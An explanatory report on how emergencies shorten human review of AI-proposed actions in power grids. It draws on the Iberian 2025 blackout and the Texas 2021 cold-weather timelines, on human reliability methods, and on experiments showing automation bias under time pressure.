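# Human review of AI actions on infrastructure during emergencies

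## What AI systems do in infrastructure and how emergencies shorten review

Operators of power grids, communications networks, cloud services and cyber defences use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise them and, in some places, to act for them. In human review, a person checks an action the AI has proposed or completed, and can stop, change or reverse it. Normally, a reviewer can spend an hour on that check or send the proposal back with questions. During an outage, a cyberattack or a threat to public safety, the same reviewer may have only a few minutes, incomplete data and several other problems to handle.

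Grid conditions can change while an operator is reviewing an AI system's proposal. Suppose three identical transmission lines bring 1,500 megawatts into a city, 500 on each, and each line can safely carry 800. A storm knocks out one of them. The other two now carry 750 megawatts each, which is within their limit but leaves almost no margin. An AI assistant in the control room proposes connecting a fourth line, which is normally disconnected, so that a neighbouring substation can take part of the load. Before agreeing, the operator must check whether that substation has spare capacity and whether a repair crew is working on the fourth line. While she checks, a second line fails. The last one now carries all 1,500 megawatts, nearly twice its limit, but the assistant computed its proposal for a grid with two of the lines still working.

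Software like this is plausible, although the numbers above are invented. Schäfer and Kummerow, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, built an agent that relieves overloaded lines by changing the layout of a distribution grid or adjusting its transformers. In their first experiments, which used simulation models, the agent relieved overloads consistently across several operating scenarios.

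### Cascades, protection systems and control rooms

In a cascading failure, the loss of one component overloads or disconnects others. Electricity flows over every available path, so when a line disconnects, its load shifts immediately to neighbouring lines. If one of those then exceeds its limit and disconnects, the rest must carry even more. Cascades can also spread through voltage problems, as in the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 planning rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. The three lines in the example met that rule before the storm but no longer did once the first line failed. The operator then had to restore some margin before the next loss.

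Protection systems, which follow fixed rules, work much faster than she does, disconnecting or shutting down plant within fractions of a second. A relay on a line measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker if the readings cross a set threshold, protecting the line from damage. But the relay responds mainly to conditions on its own part of the grid, and disconnecting one line to protect it may overload another. On a larger scale, when the grid's frequency falls too far, automatic equipment deliberately disconnects some electricity customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. Engineers check the settings long beforehand and study the results later, but nobody approves these actions as they happen.

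People in control rooms handle the slower, less predictable work. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Operators at these centres can see more of the high-voltage network than staff at a power station or a local distribution centre can. They reroute power, ask generators to change their output and, if necessary, order load shedding themselves.

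Data centres are putting some strain on that division of labour. AZoM reported in July 2026 that their demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, too fast for existing protection systems or control-room staff to handle. In the same article, Todd Hay, a researcher at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), argues for automated tools that sort the data first so that a person can still make an informed decision.

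### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

An engineer can write a relay's rule on one page and test it against every condition it mentions. Someone reviewing an action taken under that rule can check whether its condition held. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, defines machine learning as the part of AI in which systems learn from data and experience without explicit programming. A learned model may therefore have no such condition to check, so the reviewer has to judge the output on its merits or trust an explanation that other software has generated.

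RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly. Severe emergencies are rare, so there is usually little data on them. A model's advice is therefore likely to be least proven in severe emergencies, when reviewers also have the least time to question it.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, but the energy industry uses the term loosely. According to Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German article on agents in grid operation, the German Energy Agency applies it to specialised software components that cooperate under set rules, while the country's federal cybersecurity office uses it for software based on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step.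 The article proposes a more useful test based on access rights. If a system can only read data, a person has to turn its output into action, but a system that can also write may change something by itself. This distinction matters most in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, because a command from a system with write access can open a breaker. Cyber agencies from several countries have issued joint guidance on AI in OT.

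### Three degrees of authority

The German electrical engineering association VDE defined six levels of autonomy for grid operation in 2020, from fully manual to fully automatic. Three levels are enough for designing review: advice, action after a reviewer approves or a veto window expires, and action without approval. A quick way to tell them apart is by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

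An advisory system only recommends actions, and a person has to carry them out through the ordinary controls. A current example is GridCompanion, a language-model agent for grid control rooms. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *GridCompanion* (2025) announced that the agent would give operators recommended actions, reports and visualisations. A pilot of an agent of this kind began with three German grid operators in February 2026. According to Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future*, the agent performs the usual analysis steps and the staff decide. Haufe notes that the agent in the pilots has read-only access and calls analysis tools that programmers have fixed in advance. It can therefore fetch data and run analyses on its own, but it cannot switch anything.

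Advice still needs review. Fraunhofer says one reason for building the agent is that trained staff are hard to find, since an operator takes one to two years to train. Inexperienced operators have the most to gain from such a tool but are probably the least able to spot its mistakes. They are also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

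At the next level, the software can carry out the action itself, but a person controls whether it does, through either prior approval or a veto window. Under prior approval, the software waits until a person agrees, so a distracted reviewer delays the action. With a veto window, the software acts after a set period unless a person stops it, so a distracted reviewer lets the action through.

Conventional automation provides an example of prior approval. Many utilities use a scheme called FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) on the feeders that carry power to homes and businesses. The software works out which section of a feeder has failed, opens the switches on either side of it, and closes another switch so that a neighbouring feeder can supply the healthy sections. GE Vernova's *What is Self-Healing Grid Technology?*, a vendor's page, describes a utility that first tried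 FLISR on a small group of feeders. During this pilot, the software detected faults and proposed switching plans for operators to approve. After the pilot succeeded, the utility took six months to extend the scheme to all of its more than 1,000 feeders, where FLISR now issues the commands itself while operators monitor it.

Language-model agents that need approval before acting are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), by two engineers at the French transmission operator RTE, proposes a workflow in which a planning agent breaks a request into steps, the user validates the plan, and other agents run it, returning for validation when a new round of actions begins. The engineers have built the first part, an interface that lets an agent operate RTE's simulation software. In preliminary tests, including some on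 grids of realistic size, an agent completed an N-1 analysis in several steps. The agents run studies and do not control the live grid. Even so, Picault and Goubet want explicit human validation for critical actions, and they would not give users in grid operations the tools that alter a network's structure.

When a system acts without approval, the action goes ahead whether or not a person responds, which leaves only after-the-fact review. Automatic FLISR works this way, though it may only isolate a fault and reroute power around it. National Grid has it in place for about a third of its customers in Massachusetts and 17% of those in New York. By the company's own figures, it cuts the number of customers who lose power in bad weather by 10 to 11% across the two states.

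Deployed FLISR generally relies on programmed logic and a model of the network, so its record is weak evidence of how a learned model would behave in the same role. University at Buffalo's *AI could remediate future power outages, study finds* (2024) reports a learned model that reroutes electricity within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve the action first. The researchers demonstrated it in a research article, not on a utility's feeders.

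Learned systems act without approval where a mistake does less harm. RAND describes AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. When its researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, this more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Haufe describes a pilot at a German distribution company in which software reads planning documents, requests any that are missing and copies details into the planning records, while staff do the checking. The agent in the planning office therefore writes data, while the agent in the control room only reads them. Treating all planning systems as safe and all operations systems as dangerous would miss this difference.

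### Where grid operators use AI now

Most current uses of AI in infrastructure advise operators or produce forecasts. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the international power engineering association CIGRE, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's working group selected five uses that were mature and of interest to the sector: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, so it largely predates language-model agents. The group was already worried that reduced human oversight would leave operators with less understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

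In August 2025, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was using tools to forecast how much charge the grid's batteries held and how much power large flexible customers would draw, as far as a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT listed emergency advice only as a potential use, suggesting that language models could recommend load shedding to operators under stress. In the same white paper, it cautioned that these models are less reliable in critical applications because they are probabilistic. Both points seem right, and together they make a strong case for having a person review any such recommendation before customers lose power.

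American laboratories are working on emergency uses of AI for the grid. Choi and colleagues introduce eGridGPT, a language-model system for control rooms from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and call rigorous testing, validation and human oversight crucial. PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools that could help operators decide on power shutoffs during wildfires or on how to protect the grid from an attack. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy funded the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution systems, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. These are evaluations and research awards, not deployed systems.

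RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, raising the number of operators with AI capabilities. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected actions. A reviewer in one control room could therefore approve an action that is sound for her own network but confuses the operators of neighbouring ones.

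There are very few public accounts of a learned AI system acting on infrastructure during an emergency. The language-model systems described above advise, run studies or handle paperwork, and the schemes that switch live equipment in a storm are mostly conventional automation. Utilities have disclosed so little that it is hard to judge how far this reflects actual practice. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told the state's utility regulator that utilities there use AI but that the extent is not publicly available. New York's regulator voted on 17 September 2026 to require utilities to report on AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). For now, much of the evidence on hurried review comes from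 conventional automation and from people making urgent changes themselves. This evidence applies fairly well to the limits of human attention, but less well to how learned models fail.

### Four ways an emergency weakens review

An emergency shortens the time available, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when an action still helps. The time required for a person to notice the problem, understand it, make a decision and have it carried out does not shrink to match. When the time required exceeds the time available, prior approval comes too late to help.

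Emergencies also require many decisions at once. A storm that damages forty feeders can leave two operators with forty switching plans to review. Each plan might be easy to check by itself, but several may rely on the same spare capacity, so approving one can make another unsafe.

The reviewer may lose the review channel, meaning the displays, data, communications and login systems needed to see and stop an action. Those systems depend on electricity and networks too, and an intruder has good reason to attack them first.

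Some organisations have an emergency exception, a rule that lets an operator skip a normal control when stated emergency conditions hold. If nobody has defined when the emergency ends, the control can stay off long afterwards.

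## Measuring the time available for review

Someone designing a review has to compare the time available with the time required for each kind of action separately, because actions stop being useful at different times. For example, closing a switch may still help a few minutes before a power line fails, but calling up a power station that takes an hour to start will not.

The time required includes carrying the decision out, so the deadline for the decision itself comes before the moment when the action must take effect:

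*latest useful decision = last moment at which the action helps − time needed to carry it out*

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 and the switching that would relieve it takes six minutes, so the operator has to decide by 14:14. If the overload first appears on her display at 14:05, she has nine minutes to notice it, understand it and decide. If an AI assistant then needs three minutes to compute a proposal, she has at most six minutes to review it.

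### How to time a review

Noticing starts when the data first show trouble and ends when a person attends to it. Control systems usually timestamp alarms and acknowledgements, so an analyst can read this interval from the log. The result can be misleading, because an operator facing hundreds of alarms may acknowledge a whole screen to silence the noise. A better marker of the end of the interval is her first action that makes sense only if she has seen the problem, such as opening the display for the right substation or phoning its staff. With an AI system in the control room, she also has to notice that a proposal is waiting.

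Understanding is the hardest part to time, since it may leave no trace in a log. Recordings of telephone calls help, because people tend to tell colleagues what they think is wrong. In a simulator, the instructor knows the true fault and can write down when the operator first names it. Researchers can also freeze the exercise without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed this method in the 1980s. If the operator is reviewing an AI's proposal, researchers should also ask about the proposal, for instance which lines it assumes are in service. These interruptions distort the timing, so it is better to freeze some runs and time others.

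Deciding ends with an order, an approval or a rejection, and the log normally records the time of the click. Reviewers often spend part of this interval consulting a supervisor or a neighbouring control room. Carrying out the decision runs from the order to the confirmed change in the equipment. Telemetry shows when a breaker opened or a generator reached its new output, but the analyst should count from the order so that phone calls and travel by field crews are included.

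These measurements have predictable biases. Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so they notice it faster than they would on an ordinary night shift. Some do not find the fault before the exercise ends. If the exercise lasted 20 minutes, the analyst should record their time as "more than 20 minutes", because dropping those runs makes the crew look quicker than it is. Clocks must also be synchronized across sites, since the order of events in a cascade can depend on fractions of a second.

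### The Iberian blackout, minute by minute

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good case for measuring review time because investigators have reconstructed it in unusual detail. The evidence can show how long a reviewer would have had, but not how well an AI system would have performed, because it concerns manual switching and conventional protection systems. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two from grid operators not directly affected by the blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

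The problem was high voltage, which lightly loaded transmission lines tend to cause. Operators hold voltage down with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, and with generators that can absorb it too. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), many of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant therefore absorbed less when it cut its output and none when it disconnected, regardless of the voltage.

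At 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began swinging back and forth about 0.6 times a second, lasting nearly five minutes. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's transmission grid operator, Red Eléctrica, describes the control room's response. Operators connected extra lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and changed how a direct-current link to France was running. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the swings had pulled voltage down. The oscillation returned at 12:16, and they disconnected more reactors. Red Eléctrica has an interest in how its own actions look, but its account of the sequence broadly matches the panel's.

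A slower oscillation, familiar across the European grid, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. The operators connected more lines and cut exports again, this time to Portugal as well as France. These measures damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded and fewer reactors connected, and both changes raise voltage. From 12:22 the operators could see voltage rising across the country and began reconnecting reactors. They also decided to bring more conventional power stations online, and chose a gas plant in Andalusia that needed an hour and a half to start.

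At 12:30 voltage was still within Spain's operating limits. Two minutes later it started to rise quickly as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and small rooftop systems disconnected, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report. Generators then began to disconnect as well.

| Time | Event | Seconds before collapse |
|---|---|---|
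| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins its fast rise | 84 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW begins to disconnect across several provinces | 7 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 5 |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | 3 |
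| 12:33:24 | The system collapses | 0 |

Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Red Eléctrica and Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), both put the collapse at 12:33:24. The official accounts differ more on how much generation was lost in the third wave. Red Eléctrica identified 834 megawatts but estimated from the fall in frequency that the true figure was nearer 1,150, while ENTSO-E gives 928. The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, though Power Magazine gives less than 90 seconds because it counts from the start of the fast voltage rise.

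### Finding the last useful decision

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip, too soon for any human review. Even automatic load shedding failed to stop the collapse, although it worked as designed. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and here disconnecting customers reduced the load on the grid, which raised the voltage further. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's conclusion that the loss of synchronism would have happened even with significantly higher inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency.

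The 57 seconds before the Granada trip were too short for the control room to use all the equipment it had in reserve, even though voltage was visibly climbing. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in service at 12:32. Spain's operators connected reactors manually, and each switching operation took too long for the rest to be connected before the disconnections began. EPRG (2026), a research group at the University of Cambridge, describes the rise as "not unexpected" and attributes the slow response partly to manual reactors and partly to transformers that wait before adjusting, to avoid unnecessary operations.

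The last human decision that could have mattered therefore probably fell between 12:22 and 12:32, when voltage was rising but no large plant had yet disconnected. This is an inference from the timings, and nobody can determine the exact minute. A simulation by Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, gives it some support. He estimated that at 12:30 the grid could lose 1,268 megawatts of generation before voltage, measured at a substation in the south, rose uncontrollably. If the operators had reversed the line and reactor switching they had done since 12:00, the grid could have lost 2,964 megawatts, well above the roughly 2,000 lost in the three waves.

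Rouco's result needs some care, partly because Endesa and Iberdrola, which commissioned the work, both own conventional power stations of the type that ENTSO-E criticised for weak voltage control. Reversing all the switching would also have disconnected the lines that had just calmed the oscillations, which might then have returned. The simulation compares two states of the grid but doesn't test whether anyone could have moved from one to the other in ten minutes. The result is therefore decent evidence that the switching mattered, but it does little to show that the operators had a safe alternative.

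The deadline for starting the gas plant was much earlier. To help by 12:32, a start taking an hour and a half would have had to begin by about 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation. The control room chose the plant after that time, so faster review could not have made it available by 12:32. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the public accounts do not discuss why operators did not use hydroelectric plants, which grids elsewhere often bring online to damp oscillations. Hydroelectric plants generally start much faster than gas plants, so the decision to start one might have had a later deadline.

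### When the clock started

The start of the available time is harder to determine. Red Eléctrica maintains that there was no sign at 12:00 of the coming blackout. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. EPRI, in a review that Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, says that voltage at several places had entered the emergency range during the morning. The grid operator and the generating companies have been blaming each other for the blackout, so neither side is a neutral source for the starting time.

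A sign is also useful only if operators can see it. The final report found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying, according to pv magazine, so they could not see that the gap was growing. With better instruments, a control room would have had more time in the same disturbance because its operators would have seen the problem earlier.

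Fixed voltage limits would have been a poor trigger for review that day. Red Eléctrica reports that voltage was within operating limits at 12:30, two minutes before the fast rise. A section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) adds that voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its nominal value for only 16 seconds during the incident. Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no formal high-voltage violation during the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. Rouco proposes monitoring how fast voltage changes instead. His measure flagged the morning of 28 April and two unstable days the week before, and it reached 70 kilovolts per minute just before the collapse. But he devised it after the blackout, and a fair test would also have to count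 false alarms on uneventful days.

The control room's software may have lagged behind its operators' actions. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Tools that assess grid security typically rerun every five or ten minutes, or when triggered, so rapid switching can make their results out of date. On a five-minute cycle, they would have run twice in the ten minutes from 12:22. EPRI adds that the published reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had. An AI assistant using such assessments would base its proposals on data as old as those assessments, so the reviewer would need to see the time of the data as well as the proposal.

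After the blackout, the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors because manual switching had been too slow. The operator would then no longer have to approve the switching of each reactor.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to a similar collapse during a cold spell in February 2021, but there the control room acted in time. Freezing weather and natural gas shortages knocked out generators across the state. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a presentation by the US energy regulator on its joint inquiry with the body that sets grid reliability standards, puts the average loss at 34,000 megawatts for more than two days, nearly half the Texas grid's record winter demand at the time.

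The grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz when there is too little generation. Texas rules require generators to stay connected for at least nine minutes when frequency is just below 59.4 hertz. After that, their own protection systems may disconnect them, which would worsen the shortage and could bring down the whole grid. ERCOT ordered its first load shedding at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February and ordered more as generators kept failing, but the frequency still fell below 59.4 hertz shortly before 2 a.m. ERCOT told its board nine days later that the frequency had stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds before further load shedding brought it back up. That left 4 minutes and 37 seconds before generators could start to disconnect.

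The official inquiries support this account. Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation for the reliability body, gives the lowest frequency as 59.3 hertz, and FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) confirms that operators ordered the load shedding to avoid blackouts of entire systems. According to Coleman, load shedding in Texas peaked at 20,000 megawatts, and the request to shed load stayed in force for 70.5 hours.

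Four and a half minutes would normally be very little time for a decision of that size, but in Texas most of the work was already done. Generators had been failing for hours, so the operators knew about the problem and were watching frequency. Low frequency means that demand exceeds supply, and load shedding, a holding action, directly corrects it. ERCOT also had standing procedures for ordering cuts through the transmission companies. The operators needed time for little more than judging how many megawatts to cut and having the companies carry out the order.

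The Texas operators also had a known deadline, because the nine-minute rule was written down. Spanish operators could not have calculated how long they had left. Power Magazine reports that some generators had protection set to disconnect below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some disconnected instantly. To tell reviewers reliably how much time they have, a grid operator first has to check the protection settings of plants it does not own.

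### How reliability analysts turn time into error

Nuclear engineers have estimated for decades how likely a control-room crew is to fail when time is short. Their field, human reliability analysis, produces an error probability for each task so that risk models can include human errors alongside pump and valve failures. Its numbers come from nuclear plants and conventional equipment, and none of the methods below was designed for a person reviewing AI proposals.

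The best-known time curve belongs to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1983. It gives the probability that a crew has still not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time:

| Minutes since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
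| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, each extra ten minutes cuts the probability of a failed diagnosis tenfold. If a second event arrives while the crew is still working on the first, THERP shifts the curve ten minutes later, so the chance of missing the second event after 20 minutes is 0.1. Swain and Guttmann put wide bounds on these estimates. Their value for a single event at 20 minutes is 0.01, but it could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. The curve covers only diagnosis, and carrying out the response takes additional time.

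SPAR-H, a simpler method that David Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory published for the NRC in 2005, starts from a standard error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and available time. If the time is inadequate, the method treats failure as certain. For diagnosis, the time factor is 10 when time is barely adequate, which SPAR-H defines as about two-thirds of what the task normally takes. The factor is 1 for normal time, and 0.1 or 0.01 when the crew has both more time than it needs and more than half an hour.

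Barely adequate time alone raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.1. High stress doubles it and a very complex situation multiplies it by five, which would bring the probability to 1. To keep results below 1, SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more factors are adverse, which gives a probability of about 0.5 here.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, is the most useful of the three for designing review, because it separates running out of time from making a mistake. It calculates the probability of failure as

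*P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)*

where *Pt* is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and *Pc* is the chance that the crew gets it wrong even with enough time. For *Pc*, IDHEAS-ECA looks separately at detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, which is close to the four parts of a review described above. For *Pt*, the analyst has to supply a distribution of times, ideally from simulator runs and logs.

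These methods give more precise estimates than their evidence supports. Swain and Guttmann relied largely on expert judgement for the time curve because there was little data on crews failing to diagnose real accidents. Gertman and colleagues set many of SPAR-H's multipliers by comparison with earlier methods, including THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP does not independently confirm either. Researchers later compared predictions with the performance of real crews in full-scale simulators at Halden in Norway and at an American plant. They found large differences between methods and between analysts applying the same method. IDHEAS-ECA draws on a broader set of human-error studies, but many come from laboratories and other industries, so it is unclear how well their findings transfer.

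For review of AI actions, the published probabilities are best treated as rough guides to how quickly errors rise when time runs short. The calculation of *Pt* is more reliable, because an organisation can measure its own reviewers.

### An invented example

Suppose a utility uses a simulator to time its operators as they review an AI system's switching proposals, from the first alarm to the confirmed switching. In this invented example, the median review takes 6 minutes. The times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.6. This distribution suits response times, which cannot fall below zero and sometimes run very long. About two-thirds of the reviews take between 3.3 and 10.9 minutes.

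The chance of running out of time when *t* minutes are available is

*Pt = 1 − Φ( ln(t/6) / 0.6 )*

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which any spreadsheet can compute. The second column below gives the result. The third adds a 5% chance of a wrong decision despite enough time, using the IDHEAS-ECA formula. The last column goes back to timing alone, but treats the time available as uncertain too, with a log standard deviation of 0.5 around the stated value.

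| Minutes available | Out of time | Out of time or wrong | Out of time, if the deadline is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 64% | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 7% | 6% |

If the review window were set at the median review time of 6 minutes, half of all reviews would finish too late. Keeping late reviews below 5% would require a window of about 16 minutes. A two-minute veto window would expire before 97% of these reviews were complete, so the AI system would in effect be acting without approval.

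Having 20 minutes for review instead of 5 also changes what is worth fixing. At 5 minutes, nearly all failures come from late decisions, so a more careful reviewer would hardly help. At 20 minutes, most come from wrong decisions, so the quality of the check matters more than its speed.

The last column shows that an uncertain deadline is dangerous even when the average looks comfortable. With 20 minutes nominally available, uncertainty nearly triples the chance of running out of time. These figures rest on the assumption that the time available and the time needed for review vary independently, which is probably too optimistic for a real emergency. The worst disturbances tend to move fastest and to be the hardest to understand, so the shortest deadlines will often coincide with the slowest reviews.

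SPAR-H would give a more favorable estimate. If 6 minutes is the normal time for the task, 4 minutes counts as barely adequate, and the chance of a wrong diagnosis would be 0.1 before adjusting for other factors. On the lognormal curve, 75% of reviews would still be unfinished after 4 minutes. SPAR-H assumes that a crew short of time speeds up and makes more mistakes, whereas the simulator times show how long the reviews took. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether this utility's reviewers can work faster under pressure, which the utility could test by repeating the exercise with a deadline.

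On the Iberian timeline, these invented reviewers would have finished about four times in five if they had started at 12:22 and needed the switching in place by 12:32. In the 57 seconds between the fast rise in voltage and the Granada trip, about one review in a thousand would have finished. Better displays and training might halve the median review time to 3 minutes, but fewer than three reviews in a hundred would then finish within those 57 seconds. Human review belongs before the fast phase of a cascade, while voltage or frequency is drifting and an operator can still refuse a proposal or ask for another. A person has to review the rule and settings beforehand for anything that must act during the fast phase.

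## Judging what a hurried reviewer can catch

A reviewer who answers in time can still approve a bad action. The invented utility in the previous section had a 5% chance of a wrong decision at every deadline, but real reviewers' error rates are unlikely to stay constant. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people judge automated advice under time pressure, mostly with members of the public looking at luggage scans, photographs of faces or logic puzzles. A utility cannot use these experiments to estimate its own operators' error rate, but they can help show what changes when people have less time for the same task.

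### Checking advice against a clock

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. Some participants worked alone, while others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either of two experiments, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid could offset some of the damage from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.

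Overall performance can hide how often people accept bad advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured this separately in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants played doctors treating imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to pick the medicine that treated the most symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short explanation. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of the groups saw a countdown that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, and the others saw no clock.

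| | Score, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure barely lowered the scores of people who had AI advice. But those who saw the advice first accepted 59% of the flawed recommendations under time pressure, up from 41% without it. Their scores held up because the AI was right most of the time and following it was quick. Half of the flawed recommendations were second-best options rather than wrong ones, and these were easier to accept, so the 59% probably overstates how often people accepted a wrong one.

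In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Their acceptance of flawed advice did not increase significantly under time pressure, going from 51% to 56%. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked against the clock, they stayed fast after the time limit was lifted, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. If operators do the same, someone coming out of a difficult hour may rush through checking the next ordinary proposal even though she has plenty of time.

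The effect of time pressure also depends on when in the decision it falls. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Cutting the time for that initial answer had no consistent effect on reliance. Cutting the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, although the results varied with the task. One reading is that people short of time keep whatever answer they already have. That would lead a hurried reviewer to keep her own diagnosis if she had made one first, but to accept the AI's if its proposal had been on the screen from the start.

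A recent experiment comes closer to the question a designer of review would ask, because the researchers planted errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial-recognition system and could change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong on six of the 78 pairs, two at each time limit.

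Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look, so hurry increased their reliance on the system's advice. The advice helped overall, raising average accuracy from 65% to 79%. But when the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The difference between time limits was not statistically significant, though with only two system errors per time limit, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The photographs had also disappeared by the time the advice appeared, whereas an operator can usually look at the data again.

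Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment with control-room operators in 2025 or 2026, and it isn't obvious whether operators would do better or worse than the online volunteers. Operators know their grid far better than a volunteer knows alien medicine, so they should recognise more bad proposals. But Hua and colleagues note that people who match faces for a living are often no better at it than novices, and emergencies tend to involve conditions that operators have rarely seen.

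### When following the advice works better

Time pressure sometimes improves results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. Rieger and Manzey looked for the same gain and did not find it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and tightened the timing towards the end. Participants used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not shift significantly.

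Some arithmetic shows why review can make things worse. Let *a* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, *s* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of right ones that she mistakenly overturns. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, and stopping a wrong answer yields the right one, review beats the AI acting alone only when

*(1 − a) × s > a × f*

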